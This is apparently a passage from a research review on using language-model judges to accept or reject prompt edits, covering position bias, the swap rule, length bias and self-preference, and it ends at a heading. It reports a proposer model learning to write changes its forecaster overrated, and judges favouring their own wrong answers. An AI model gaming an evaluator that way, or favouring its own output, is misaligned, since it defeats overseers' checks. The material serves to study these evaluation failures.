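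A published benchmark score can overstate a judge's competence. On GPQA-Diamond, Sonnet was right on 84.0% of the questions it answered, but only 62.6% when questions on which it ran out of space were counted as failures. On a newer set of similar questions, which Sonnet was less likely to have seen in training, the figure was 54.7%.

A judge's AUC on single answers affects how well it can choose between edits. Suppose one prompt gives right answers five percentage points more often than another, and a judge approves right answers at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another. The gap between the two prompts' approval rates is then the true gap multiplied by 2 × AUC − 1. With an AUC of 0.735, the five-point gap shrinks to about 2.4 points, and a gate would need four to five times as many test cases to detect it as reliably as the true gap. With an AUC of 0.5, the gap in approval rates is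 zero, so adding test cases would not help.

The researchers also ran a small experiment in which the judge did control which edits were accepted. They counted an accepted edit as a false acceptance only if it caused measurable harm. A judge "passed" if its AUC was clearly above 0.5.

| Task | Gate | Final score | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Right answers | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
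| | Judge that passed (AUC 0.735) | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| | Judge that failed (AUC 0.620) | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| | Random choice | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Right answers | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge that failed (AUC 0.425) | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
| | Random choice | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed never accepted a harmful edit, but it rejected so many useful ones that its final score was lower than random choice and even the judge that failed. Each result for factual questions averages only three runs, and the ranges for the judge that passed and for random choice overlap, so the order could be due to chance. On mathematics, both runs with the judge finished below both runs with random choice. The experiment suggests that a bad judge can do harm, but it gives no evidence that a judge with a decent AUC beats accepting edits at random.

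### When checking is easier than solving

*Competence, Not Accuracy* restricts its claim to questions with a single right answer and to judges without a scoring guide or outside evidence. Outside those conditions, a judge may be able to find a fault without solving the task. For instance, it can notice that an answer has the wrong units or that one step of a proof doesn't follow. In the shop, a judge needs only the refund policy and the order date to see that a reply wrongly promises a refund on a 45-day-old order, even if it isn't good at calming annoyed customers.

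Even within the study, Haiku's results suggest that grading can be easier than solving. Its AUC on GPQA-Diamond implies a competence of 69%, but it solved only 54% of those questions and 35% of the newer set. Seeing a worked answer may have helped it grade, though the inflation from easy questions could also explain part of the gap.

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three prompt optimizers on tasks where the prompt set requirements that the optimizer's score did not measure. The new prompts led the model to reason before writing the answer in the required format. Replies were limited to 200 tokens (word fragments), so between 13.9% and 47.0% of them ended before any answer appeared. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, the optimizers' target score still rose by 21 to 34 points.

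A judge could see that a reply had no answer without knowing any of the facts. Han and Kim found the problem with a short program that checked for missing answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every reply had an answer.

Records of an agent's run can also make failure obvious. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes agents that keep making the same change to a program while the error message stays the same. A judge can detect that the agent is stuck even if it can't fix the program itself. Similarly, SIFT's judge did not need solutions to the programming tasks to detect that an agent's new component was switched off.

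The limit from *Competence, Not Accuracy* therefore applies only to judgments that depend on knowing the answer. A judge can reject some bad edits more reliably than the formula implies because their faults are visible. If neither edit has such a fault, the judge still needs to know which replies are right.

Skill at solving problems is also not enough when the judge reads only the edit. A model could solve every problem in a mathematics test and still be unable to predict how a different model will respond to an extra sentence in its prompt. The best measurements of this separate skill come from machine learning experiments.

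### Forecasting an edit's effect before running it

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained, such as altering the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast a model learns at each stage. Testing one proposal can require a full training run, which takes about 45 GPU-hours for one of the small models. So a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, used the results of past experiments to forecast each proposal's gain.

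To check the forecasts, Lin and colleagues ran four proposals in each of 60 situations that came from neither the proposer's training nor the past experiments. The forecaster ranked between 61% and 69% of the pairs of proposals correctly. To maintain this accuracy, the team periodically ran the proposals that the forecaster rated highest and added the results to its records.

When the records stayed fixed, the forecaster's accuracy fell from 72% to 37% as the proposer's training continued, because the proposer had learned to write changes that the forecaster overrated. In one case, the forecaster predicted that an optimizer change would bring a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalised scale, but the measured result was a loss of 1.46. A judge that was accurate on earlier edits may therefore be less accurate once the proposer has adapted to it.

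*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much past results help a model rank untried changes. Its dataset contained 2,653 experiments in nine settings. Without past results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked untried changes with an average correlation of 0.51 across five settings, which corresponds to putting about 68% of pairs in the right order. With results from the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77, or about 79% of pairs.

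In one setting, the correlations for 13 models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without past results and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with past results beat the strongest without them. Giving one model more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

A simple statistical method that averages the results of the most similar past changes also did better than Opus 5 did without records in four of the five settings. This suggests keeping a log of the shop's earlier prompt edits and their measured effects, and showing it to the judge. These experiments did not test whether prompt edits are as predictable as training changes.

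In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict the scores of machine learning programs after each of 269 proposed changes. The models saw the change, the code and its current score, but no record of past experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and Kimi K3, an open model, for 69%.

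About half of the proposals were written in response to a request for plausible edits that would make the score worse. The direction of a score change is probably harder to predict in an ordinary improvement loop, where every proposal is meant to help. All five models also underestimated large effects. When the score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2.

Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts accounted for 81% of the variance in outcomes on one task and 2% on another. A judge that does well on one task may therefore do poorly on the next.

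A judge can predict scores closely and still pick the worse of two edits. *AutoDataBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the results of its own changes to training data with an average error of 0.64 points on a retrieval task, and Kimi-3 with an average error of 1.55 points. If two candidate edits differ by half a point, errors of this size can easily reverse their order. When edits have small effects, predicting no change in the score would also give a small error.

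Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, collected 11,530 prompts for questions from several benchmarks and ran each prompt ten times. They then trained a small Llama model to predict from a question and a prompt whether more than half of the answers would be right. Its predictions were correct for 83.7% of the prompts in a validation set.

This figure also tells us little about how well a judge chooses between edits. When Chen and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of success, the difficulty of the question had the largest weight, 30.9%. Two candidate prompts are tested on the same questions, so recognising the hard ones doesn't help a judge choose between the prompts. A language model's ratings of the prompt's specificity, clarity and coherence had weights of only 6.8%, 6.1% and 4.9%, although a careful reader would look for these qualities.

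### Sensible instructions that lower scores

Some instructions that look helpful tend to come before a drop in accuracy. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied logs of prompt optimizers on 11 benchmarks. Their main analysis covered 2,095 revisions, each with the accuracy before and after. They sorted the inserted text by its wording. One group contained general reminders beginning with phrases such as "make sure to" or "ensure", and another contained instructions to be brief or simple.

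For each group, they compared revisions that added such text with revisions that didn't, weighting them so that the starting prompts on both sides were similar, for example in length and room for improvement. On mathematics, revisions that added general reminders did 10.3 percentage points worse than the others. On logic problems, revisions that added instructions to be brief or simple did 8.3 points worse. Both differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

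One of the reminders was "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly", and a judge would have little reason to object to it. Gong and Wen suggest that asking for brevity may stop a model from working through a problem step by step. Prompts that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning did better on a task that involves joining the last letters of words, so the effect of an instruction also depends on the task.

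These are associations in existing logs, and the instructions may not have caused the losses. Optimizers often change several things at once, and they may add reminders when a prompt is doing badly. The result for mathematics comes mostly from one of two datasets, where the difference before weighting was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other. Average accuracy on mathematics also started at 97%, which left far more room to fall than to rise, although Gong and Wen found only a weak relation between room for improvement and gains.

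Gong and Wen didn't ask a judge to choose between the prompts, so their study can't show how often a judge would have approved the harmful edits. But it gives teams reason to distrust approval based only on an edit's wording, especially if the judge approves the same kind of wording every time.

### Random errors and shared errors

If a judge's errors are random, a gate can reduce them by collecting more verdicts. Suppose each comparison is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority of n comparisons is right, for odd n, is

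P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i comparisons out of n.

| Chance that one comparison is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

A judge that is right 60% of the time is little better than chance on a single pair of replies, but the majority verdict from 101 independent comparisons would almost certainly be right. This is why methods such as PDO can work with a mediocre judge.

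As the last row shows, if a judge is wrong more often than right on some kind of edit, more comparisons make the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose the shop's judge favours short replies, and the proposer writes an edit that shortens them by leaving out the return address. If the judge prefers the worse reply 60% of the time, a majority of 101 comparisons will favour the harmful edit 98% of the time, and the lopsided vote will look like strong evidence for it.

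A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether it is usually wrong on some edits, which limits how much repeated comparisons can help. Suppose the judge is right 65% of the time on four-fifths of edits and 40% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 60%, the same as in the first row of the table, but a majority of 25 comparisons picks the better edit only 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 80%. Further comparisons add almost nothing, because by then the majority is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second.

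Extra verdicts also add less information when their errors are even weakly correlated. If any two verdicts have a correlation of r, the average of n verdicts is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, 25 verdicts are equivalent to about seven independent ones and 101 to about nine, and the equivalent number never exceeds ten, however many verdicts are added.

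If a gate asks the judge about the same two replies 25 times, it averages out only the randomness in the judge's output. Using 25 different emails also averages out chance differences between emails. Neither method removes a preference that the judge applies to every reply. Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes, but models with similar training may make the same ones.

An edit can also change how often the judge errs. If a new sentence tells the shop's assistant to sound confident, its wrong replies may become more convincing. The judge's approval rate will then rise even if the replies are no more accurate, and testing more emails will not correct the error.

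The geometric-shapes task in Wu and colleagues' experiments looks like a case of shared error. More duels did not move the leader towards the best prompt, although the oracle found that prompt within four rounds. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 as the judge did help, making PDO's prompts for this task more accurate than SPO's at every reported judging budget.

A team can look for shared errors by sorting its labelled edits into kinds, such as edits that shorten replies and edits that add a warning, and measuring the judge's accuracy on each kind. It can also compare the accuracy of majority votes over few and many verdicts on the same edits. If accuracy levels off well below 100% as verdicts are added, the remaining errors are probably shared across verdicts, and the team needs a different judge or a test that doesn't use one.

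## Position bias and what swapping the order fixes

A judge that compares two replies has a position bias if it tends to pick one because of where it appears in the input. Suppose the shop's gate always lists the current prompt's reply before the new prompt's. A judge that favours the first reply will turn down good edits, and a majority vote over more emails will make that mistake more likely. Unlike most errors that a judge repeats across emails, this one is easy to detect, because the team can swap the two replies and ask again.

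### Consistency and direction

Researchers measure position bias in two ways. The first is consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same candidate in both orders. The second is direction, the position the judge picks more often on the remaining pairs, where it chose the same position both times. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these measures position consistency and preference fairness.

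A judge can show almost no preference for either position overall and still change its verdicts when the order is swapped, because flips towards the first position and flips towards the second cancel out in a net figure. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges on each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. On different data, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.6% of pairs when the order changed.

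Tests with identical answers can also mislead because a judge can easily see that the two answers are tied. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical answers, found a net preference of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. But the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also called ties on identical answers, and they still changed many of their verdicts on merely similar answers when the order was swapped.

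### The 2023 measurements

For that test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of the 80 open-ended questions in their MT-Bench set. They then showed each pair of similar answers to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
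| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining outputs had the wrong format. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, so part of its preference was for the label "Assistant A" rather than for the first position. In one published example, GPT-4 preferred whichever of two answers about business etiquette in Japan came first, each time giving greater detail as the reason.

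The bias depended on how different the answers were. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. The bias also depended on the subject, with consistency at 86% on mathematics and coding questions and 42% on writing, which is closer to the shop's emails.

Adding three sample judgments to the judge's prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. Its agreement with human raters stayed about the same, so a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

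### Newer judges, and attempts to correct them

Newer models still change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen 3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts did not reverse as they should have after a swap, and the best judge failed on 24.4%.

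Yin and colleagues tested whether a judge can correct the bias itself. They took 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena and used three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Google's open model Gemma 4 26B. They compared a standard prompt with three remedies:

- A warning in the prompt told the judge about position bias before it read the answers.
- An outside critic, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases including this one, commented on the verdict, and the judge then decided again.
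- In self-debiasing, the judge examined its own first verdict for signs of bias and then decided again.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Outside critic | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 60.4% | 87.8% |

The figures are consistency rates. No remedy helped all three judges, and the outside critic made all three less consistent. With 500 pairs, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain several of the smaller changes, including the drop for gpt-oss-120b under self-debiasing. Yin and colleagues' figures for Opus 4.6 with self-debiasing range from 91.2% to 92.6% across their experiments. Opus 4.6 reached 93.2% when the critique referred only to "any systematic bias" and didn't name position.

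The study reports only consistency for position bias, so it doesn't show whether the extra consistent verdicts were correct. Self-debiasing also needs additional model calls for each verdict, and a team still has to swap the order to check whether it worked.

### Why edits are exposed to this bias

When the old and new prompts produce replies of nearly equal quality, a small bias towards one position can decide the judge's verdict.

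*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured how consistency changes with the size of the quality gap. Six judges compared school reading passages for ease of understanding, and they also compared student essays. People had already rated both sets of texts. The table shows three of the judges.

| Judge | Texts | Consistent on the closest quarter of pairs | Consistent on the furthest quarter | Share of flips that favoured the first position |
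|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Passages | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Essays | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Passages | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Essays | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Passages | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Essays | 78% | 95% | 86% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Ministral leaned strongly towards the first text on one task and strongly towards the second on the other. A team therefore has to measure a judge's bias on its own task rather than look it up and subtract it.

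Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about flips on close pairs, because confusing two nearly equal texts does little damage to a ranking. Their most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B, which was consistent on only 22% of passage pairs. Its final ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Across all judges and tasks, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking quality well, but consistency on the closest pairs did not.

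This is reassuring for a method that ranks a varied pool of prompts, but less so for a gate that compares each new prompt with the current best, where most pairs are close in quality. Each mistake may be small, but if the new prompt is always in the same position, the mistakes all favor the same side, and the system adopts or rejects edits for a reason unrelated to their quality.

Published accuracy figures may leave out the cases most susceptible to position bias. Wu and colleagues report their judge's accuracy only on questions where the two prompts gave different answers. Position bias would probably have more influence where the answers matched and only the reasoning differed.

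### What the swap rule does

Zheng and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. The gate runs the judge twice, reversing the order of the candidates the second time, and counts a win only if both verdicts favour the same candidate. Otherwise it records a tie.

A short model shows what this swap rule achieves. Let A be the new prompt's reply and B the current prompt's. Write d for the judge's preference for A, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B), and b for its pull towards the first position. Then

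log-odds of picking A when A comes first = d + b,

log-odds of picking A when A comes second = d − b.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for language-model judges and traces it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on paired comparisons. If a judge sees only one order, the data can't separate a preference for A (d) from a pull towards the first position (b). *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a similar model. With both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds of choosing A gives d, and half the difference gives b.

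Most judges return a choice rather than a probability, so the gate has to work from the verdicts. Suppose the two verdicts are independent. The odds that both favour A rather than both favouring B are the product of the separate odds:

e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d).

When the judge picks the same reply in both orders, the position term cancels, so the odds that it picked A depend only on its preference between the replies, however strong its position bias is.

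If d = 0.4, a slight preference for A, then e^0.8 is about 2.23, so 69% of agreeing verdicts favour A, with or without bias. Bias changes how often the two verdicts agree. With b = 0, they agree 52% of the time. With b = 1, the judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% when it comes second, so the verdicts agree only 41% of the time.

| Preference for A (d) | Verdicts agree, no bias | Verdicts agree, b = 1 | Agreeing verdicts that favour A |
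|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 79% | 71% | 98% |

The swap rule is most useful for protecting against bad edits. Suppose the new prompt is slightly worse, so that d = −0.4, and the gate always lists the new prompt's reply first. With b = 1, the judge picks the worse reply 65% of the time, or on about 26 of 40 emails, and the gate adopts the edit. Under the swap rule, the worse reply wins on 13% of emails and the better one on 28%.

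The swap rule loses information. On 40 emails with d = 0.4, it leaves about 21 decisive results from an unbiased judge and 16 from a judge with b = 1. With the biased judge, the shop would need about 50 emails to get 21 decisive results, and each email takes two calls.

A gate can also randomise the order, as SPO does, and ask once per email. In the example, the judge would pick A 58% of the time on average, compared with 60% if it had no bias. The better candidate stays ahead, but its lead looks smaller than it is. For this reason, Cai and colleagues estimate d and b separately instead of averaging the two orders. Any single verdict can still depend on the order, so randomising works only over many comparisons.

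### How the rule performs on real judgments

Soumik tested the swap rule against human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Agreement rose from 63.5% to 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose by 0.7 to 3.0 points for the other four judges, which could be due to chance.

On LLMBar, a set of questions where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, swapping the order lowered agreement for all five judges. GPT-4o dropped from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0%. Soumik therefore advises against swapping on such material, but the scoring makes a fall almost certain. LLMBar always has a correct winner, so a tie counts as an error, and the swap rule requires a judge to be right twice. The result shows that about one in seven of GPT-4o's correct verdicts changed after the swap. In a gate that keeps the old prompt after a tie, those changes would lead to missed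 improvements rather than bad edits being adopted.

Ties can be common under the swap rule. In Soumik's MT-Bench test, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's results were ties. In *WARP* (2026), which used five judges to evaluate generated text about public opinion, the same model tied 46% of the time. When the judges in *WARP* picked a winner, they agreed with one another 85% to 100% of the time, though judges can also agree because they share a bias.

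A better prompt for the judge can reduce the ties. When Soumik combined the swap rule with a scoring guide and a request for step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4's ties fell to 12.5% and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% with the swap rule alone to 69.5%.

### What a flipped verdict means

A verdict can flip because the replies are about equally good, or because the judge is following position even though one reply is better. In the model, an unbiased judge with d = 0.4 still gives conflicting verdicts 48% of the time because its preference is weak.

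Flips over many pairs help to separate the causes, though a single flipped pair can't show which cause was at work. By the same reasoning as before, the odds that a flipped pair favours the first position rather than the second are e^(2b), whatever d is. If flips split evenly, the judge has no overall lean. GPT-4's flips in 2023 favoured the first position by 30% to 5%, which implies a b of about 0.9, so the value of 1 in the examples is realistic for a judge of that period.

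These results assume that the position effect is the same size for both candidates. If it differs, some bias remains after the swap. Suppose the pull towards the first position is 1 when A is first but 1.6 when B is first, perhaps because B opens with a confident summary. With d = 0.4, only 55% of agreeing verdicts then favour A, instead of 69%.

The percentages above also assume that the judge's two calls are independent. If the judge misreads the refund policy in the same way on both calls, its verdicts will agree and both will be wrong. The percentages also don't apply to a judge with no randomness in its output, which gives agreeing verdicts exactly when its preference is stronger than its position bias and otherwise always picks the same position. Real flips seem to depend partly on the pair. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), simple classifiers used the internal activity of four judges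 to predict which of their verdicts would change after a swap, and did better than a baseline without that information. Repeating both calls on a pair that flipped may therefore produce the same conflict.

### Length and style survive the swap

Swapping the order does not remove a judge's preference for long or well-formatted replies, because length and formatting move with the reply. In the model, this preference adds to d and not to b. Suppose A deserves a preference of 0.4, but B has headings and bullet points that are worth 0.8 to the judge. The net preference is then −0.4, and when the two verdicts agree, they favour B, the worse reply, 69% of the time. A single verdict from a judge with no position bias would favour B only 60% of the time, so the swap rule makes this error look more certain.

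Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that verdicts alone can't separate the quality of a fixed set of texts from a judge's bias toward a feature such as length. Raising the assumed quality of every long text and lowering the assumed bias toward length by a matching amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so more comparisons of the same texts don't help. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments, where up to 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split between quality and bias.

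These preferences can be strong when content is equal. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, and always chose the formatted answer when the two differed only in formatting. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly favoured formatted text. On a sample of 30 pairs, they picked it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators picked it 57% of the time on average. The judges varied more on length. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

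Clear differences in quality can outweigh style. When Yin and colleagues gave wrong answers professional formatting and left the right ones plain, Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 97.6% of the time. Like position, style probably matters most when the answers are close in quality.

Scoring replies one at a time doesn't avoid these problems and can bring back a form of position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges favoured certain positions in the list of possible scores, and that the order of the scoring criteria also affected their scores.

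Xu and colleagues measure a judge's bias toward length by showing it the same content in a short and a long version. The shop could do this with a few dozen old replies. It could also follow Soumik's advice and put both replies into the same format before the judge reads them, unless the edit under test is meant to change the format.

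## Whether models favour their own edits

In the shop, one model might write the refund sentence and then judge whether to keep it. If that model favours its own writing, the gate will let through edits that a neutral judge would refuse. The swap rule won't reveal this bias because a model's habits of wording, like length, stay with a text when the order changes.

An accurate judge that is also a strong writer should often pick its own answers, because they are often better than those of weaker models. Picking its own work often therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge biased. Self-preference is only the part of a judge's tendency to pick its own work that quality doesn't explain.

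### Measuring undeserved preference

Separating the two requires an outside standard, such as a labelled test, that shows which candidate is worse. Taking only the pairs in which the judge's own candidate is worse,

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own candidate − share in which other judges pick that same candidate.

Suppose labelled tests show that 50 of the proposer's edits are worse than the prompts they would replace. The same model approves 20 of them (40%) when it acts as judge, and other judges approve 15 on average (30%). Its self-preference is the difference, ten percentage points. The remaining 30 points are ordinary error, because judges that didn't write the edits also approve them at that rate.

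If the other judges are more skilled, some of the ten points may come from the first judge's lack of skill rather than from a preference for its own work. A researcher can avoid this problem by using a single judge and measuring how much more often it picks its own bad answer than an equally bad answer from another model.

Some studies compare judges without knowing which answer is right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than a panel of outside judges ranked them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" score, which stands in for true quality, from the score a judge gives itself. Both methods treat disagreement with the panel or the gold score as bias, so a judge that is right when the panel or gold score is wrong will also look biased.

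### Recognition and familiar wording

Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility of self-preference in 2023 but did not settle the question. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own texts because they recognise them. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then judged which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written.

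If two models judge the same pairs of summaries purely on quality, their rates of preferring their own summaries should add up to 100%. The rates added up to more than that, so at least one of the two models in each comparison was favouring its own summaries. GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them.

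Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels that showed who had written each summary. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that the first causes the second.

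Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so the 278 it lost probably include many close calls and stray votes, where even an unbiased judge could often disagree with the human vote.

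The study's proposed explanation was that judges favour familiar wording, which it measured by perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model assigns its words high probability, as it usually does for text it wrote itself. Four of the six models in the main test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

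In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was more strongly associated with a model's ability to recognise its own text and with output length than with perplexity.

### Errors that the writer and the judge share

Self-preference can also appear without either of these causes. A model that misunderstands a question writes a wrong answer, and the same misunderstanding can lead it to approve that answer.

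Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and code. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. In pairs with exactly one right answer, when the strongest judges chose their own answer, it was usually the right one. When Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

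Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is usually right. Suppose its answer is right in 90 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in 88 of those pairs and in eight of the ten where it is wrong. Then it is correct in about 92% of the cases where it picks its own answer (88 of 96), even though it misses most of its own mistakes.

The 92% figure does not hold when, as in the earlier example, only 20 of a proposer's 100 edits are real improvements. A judge with the same two rates will approve nearly all of those 20 but also 64 of the other 80, so fewer than a quarter of its approvals will be correct.

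The 86% doesn't show that Qwen favours itself, since it might be misled by any model's wrong answer to a hard question. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own worse answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the better one. They kept the judge, the question and the better answer the same. They repeated experiments from four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all.

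| Judge | Task | Cases | Average chance of picking its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Factual questions | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 145 | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
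| GPT-4 | News summaries | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when another model had written the worse answer. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was more likely to pick the worse summary if another model had written it than if GPT-4 had. But this result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse.

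Two answers that both lose to a third can still differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, first using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, then using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both results were consistent with the original analysis but less precise.

On factual questions, the remaining bias rose steadily with the size of the Qwen model, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Chen and colleagues had found that judges were less likely to pick their own wrong answers when they reasoned before the verdict. But with the control in place, reasoning had mixed results, and self-preference rose in the Qwen models.

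When a model decides which edits a system accepts, its total error matters as well as the part due to self-preference. Approving a harmful edit does the same damage whether the judge can't detect the fault or favours familiar wording. The cause matters when a team chooses a remedy, because replacing the judge with another model of similar skill removes only the errors due to self-preference.

### Newer judges and stricter criteria

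Pombal and colleagues tested whether clear criteria limit bias in 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, a judge decided whether a program passed each of a series of tests, and the researchers could check every verdict by running the program.

GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when judging its own code as when judging an unrelated model's. For Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its error rate on other models' code was probably very low, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. A strong programmer's remaining bugs may also be harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups.

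Other tasks showed less bias. On checks such as whether a reply contained any commas, only two of the 12 judges had a statistically clear self-preference. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100, while both Llama judges scored their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

Among the open models, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than when the judge checked one output against a list of criteria. This is a drawback of pairwise comparison, although it led to better prompts than average marks did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

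### When the proposer is also the judge

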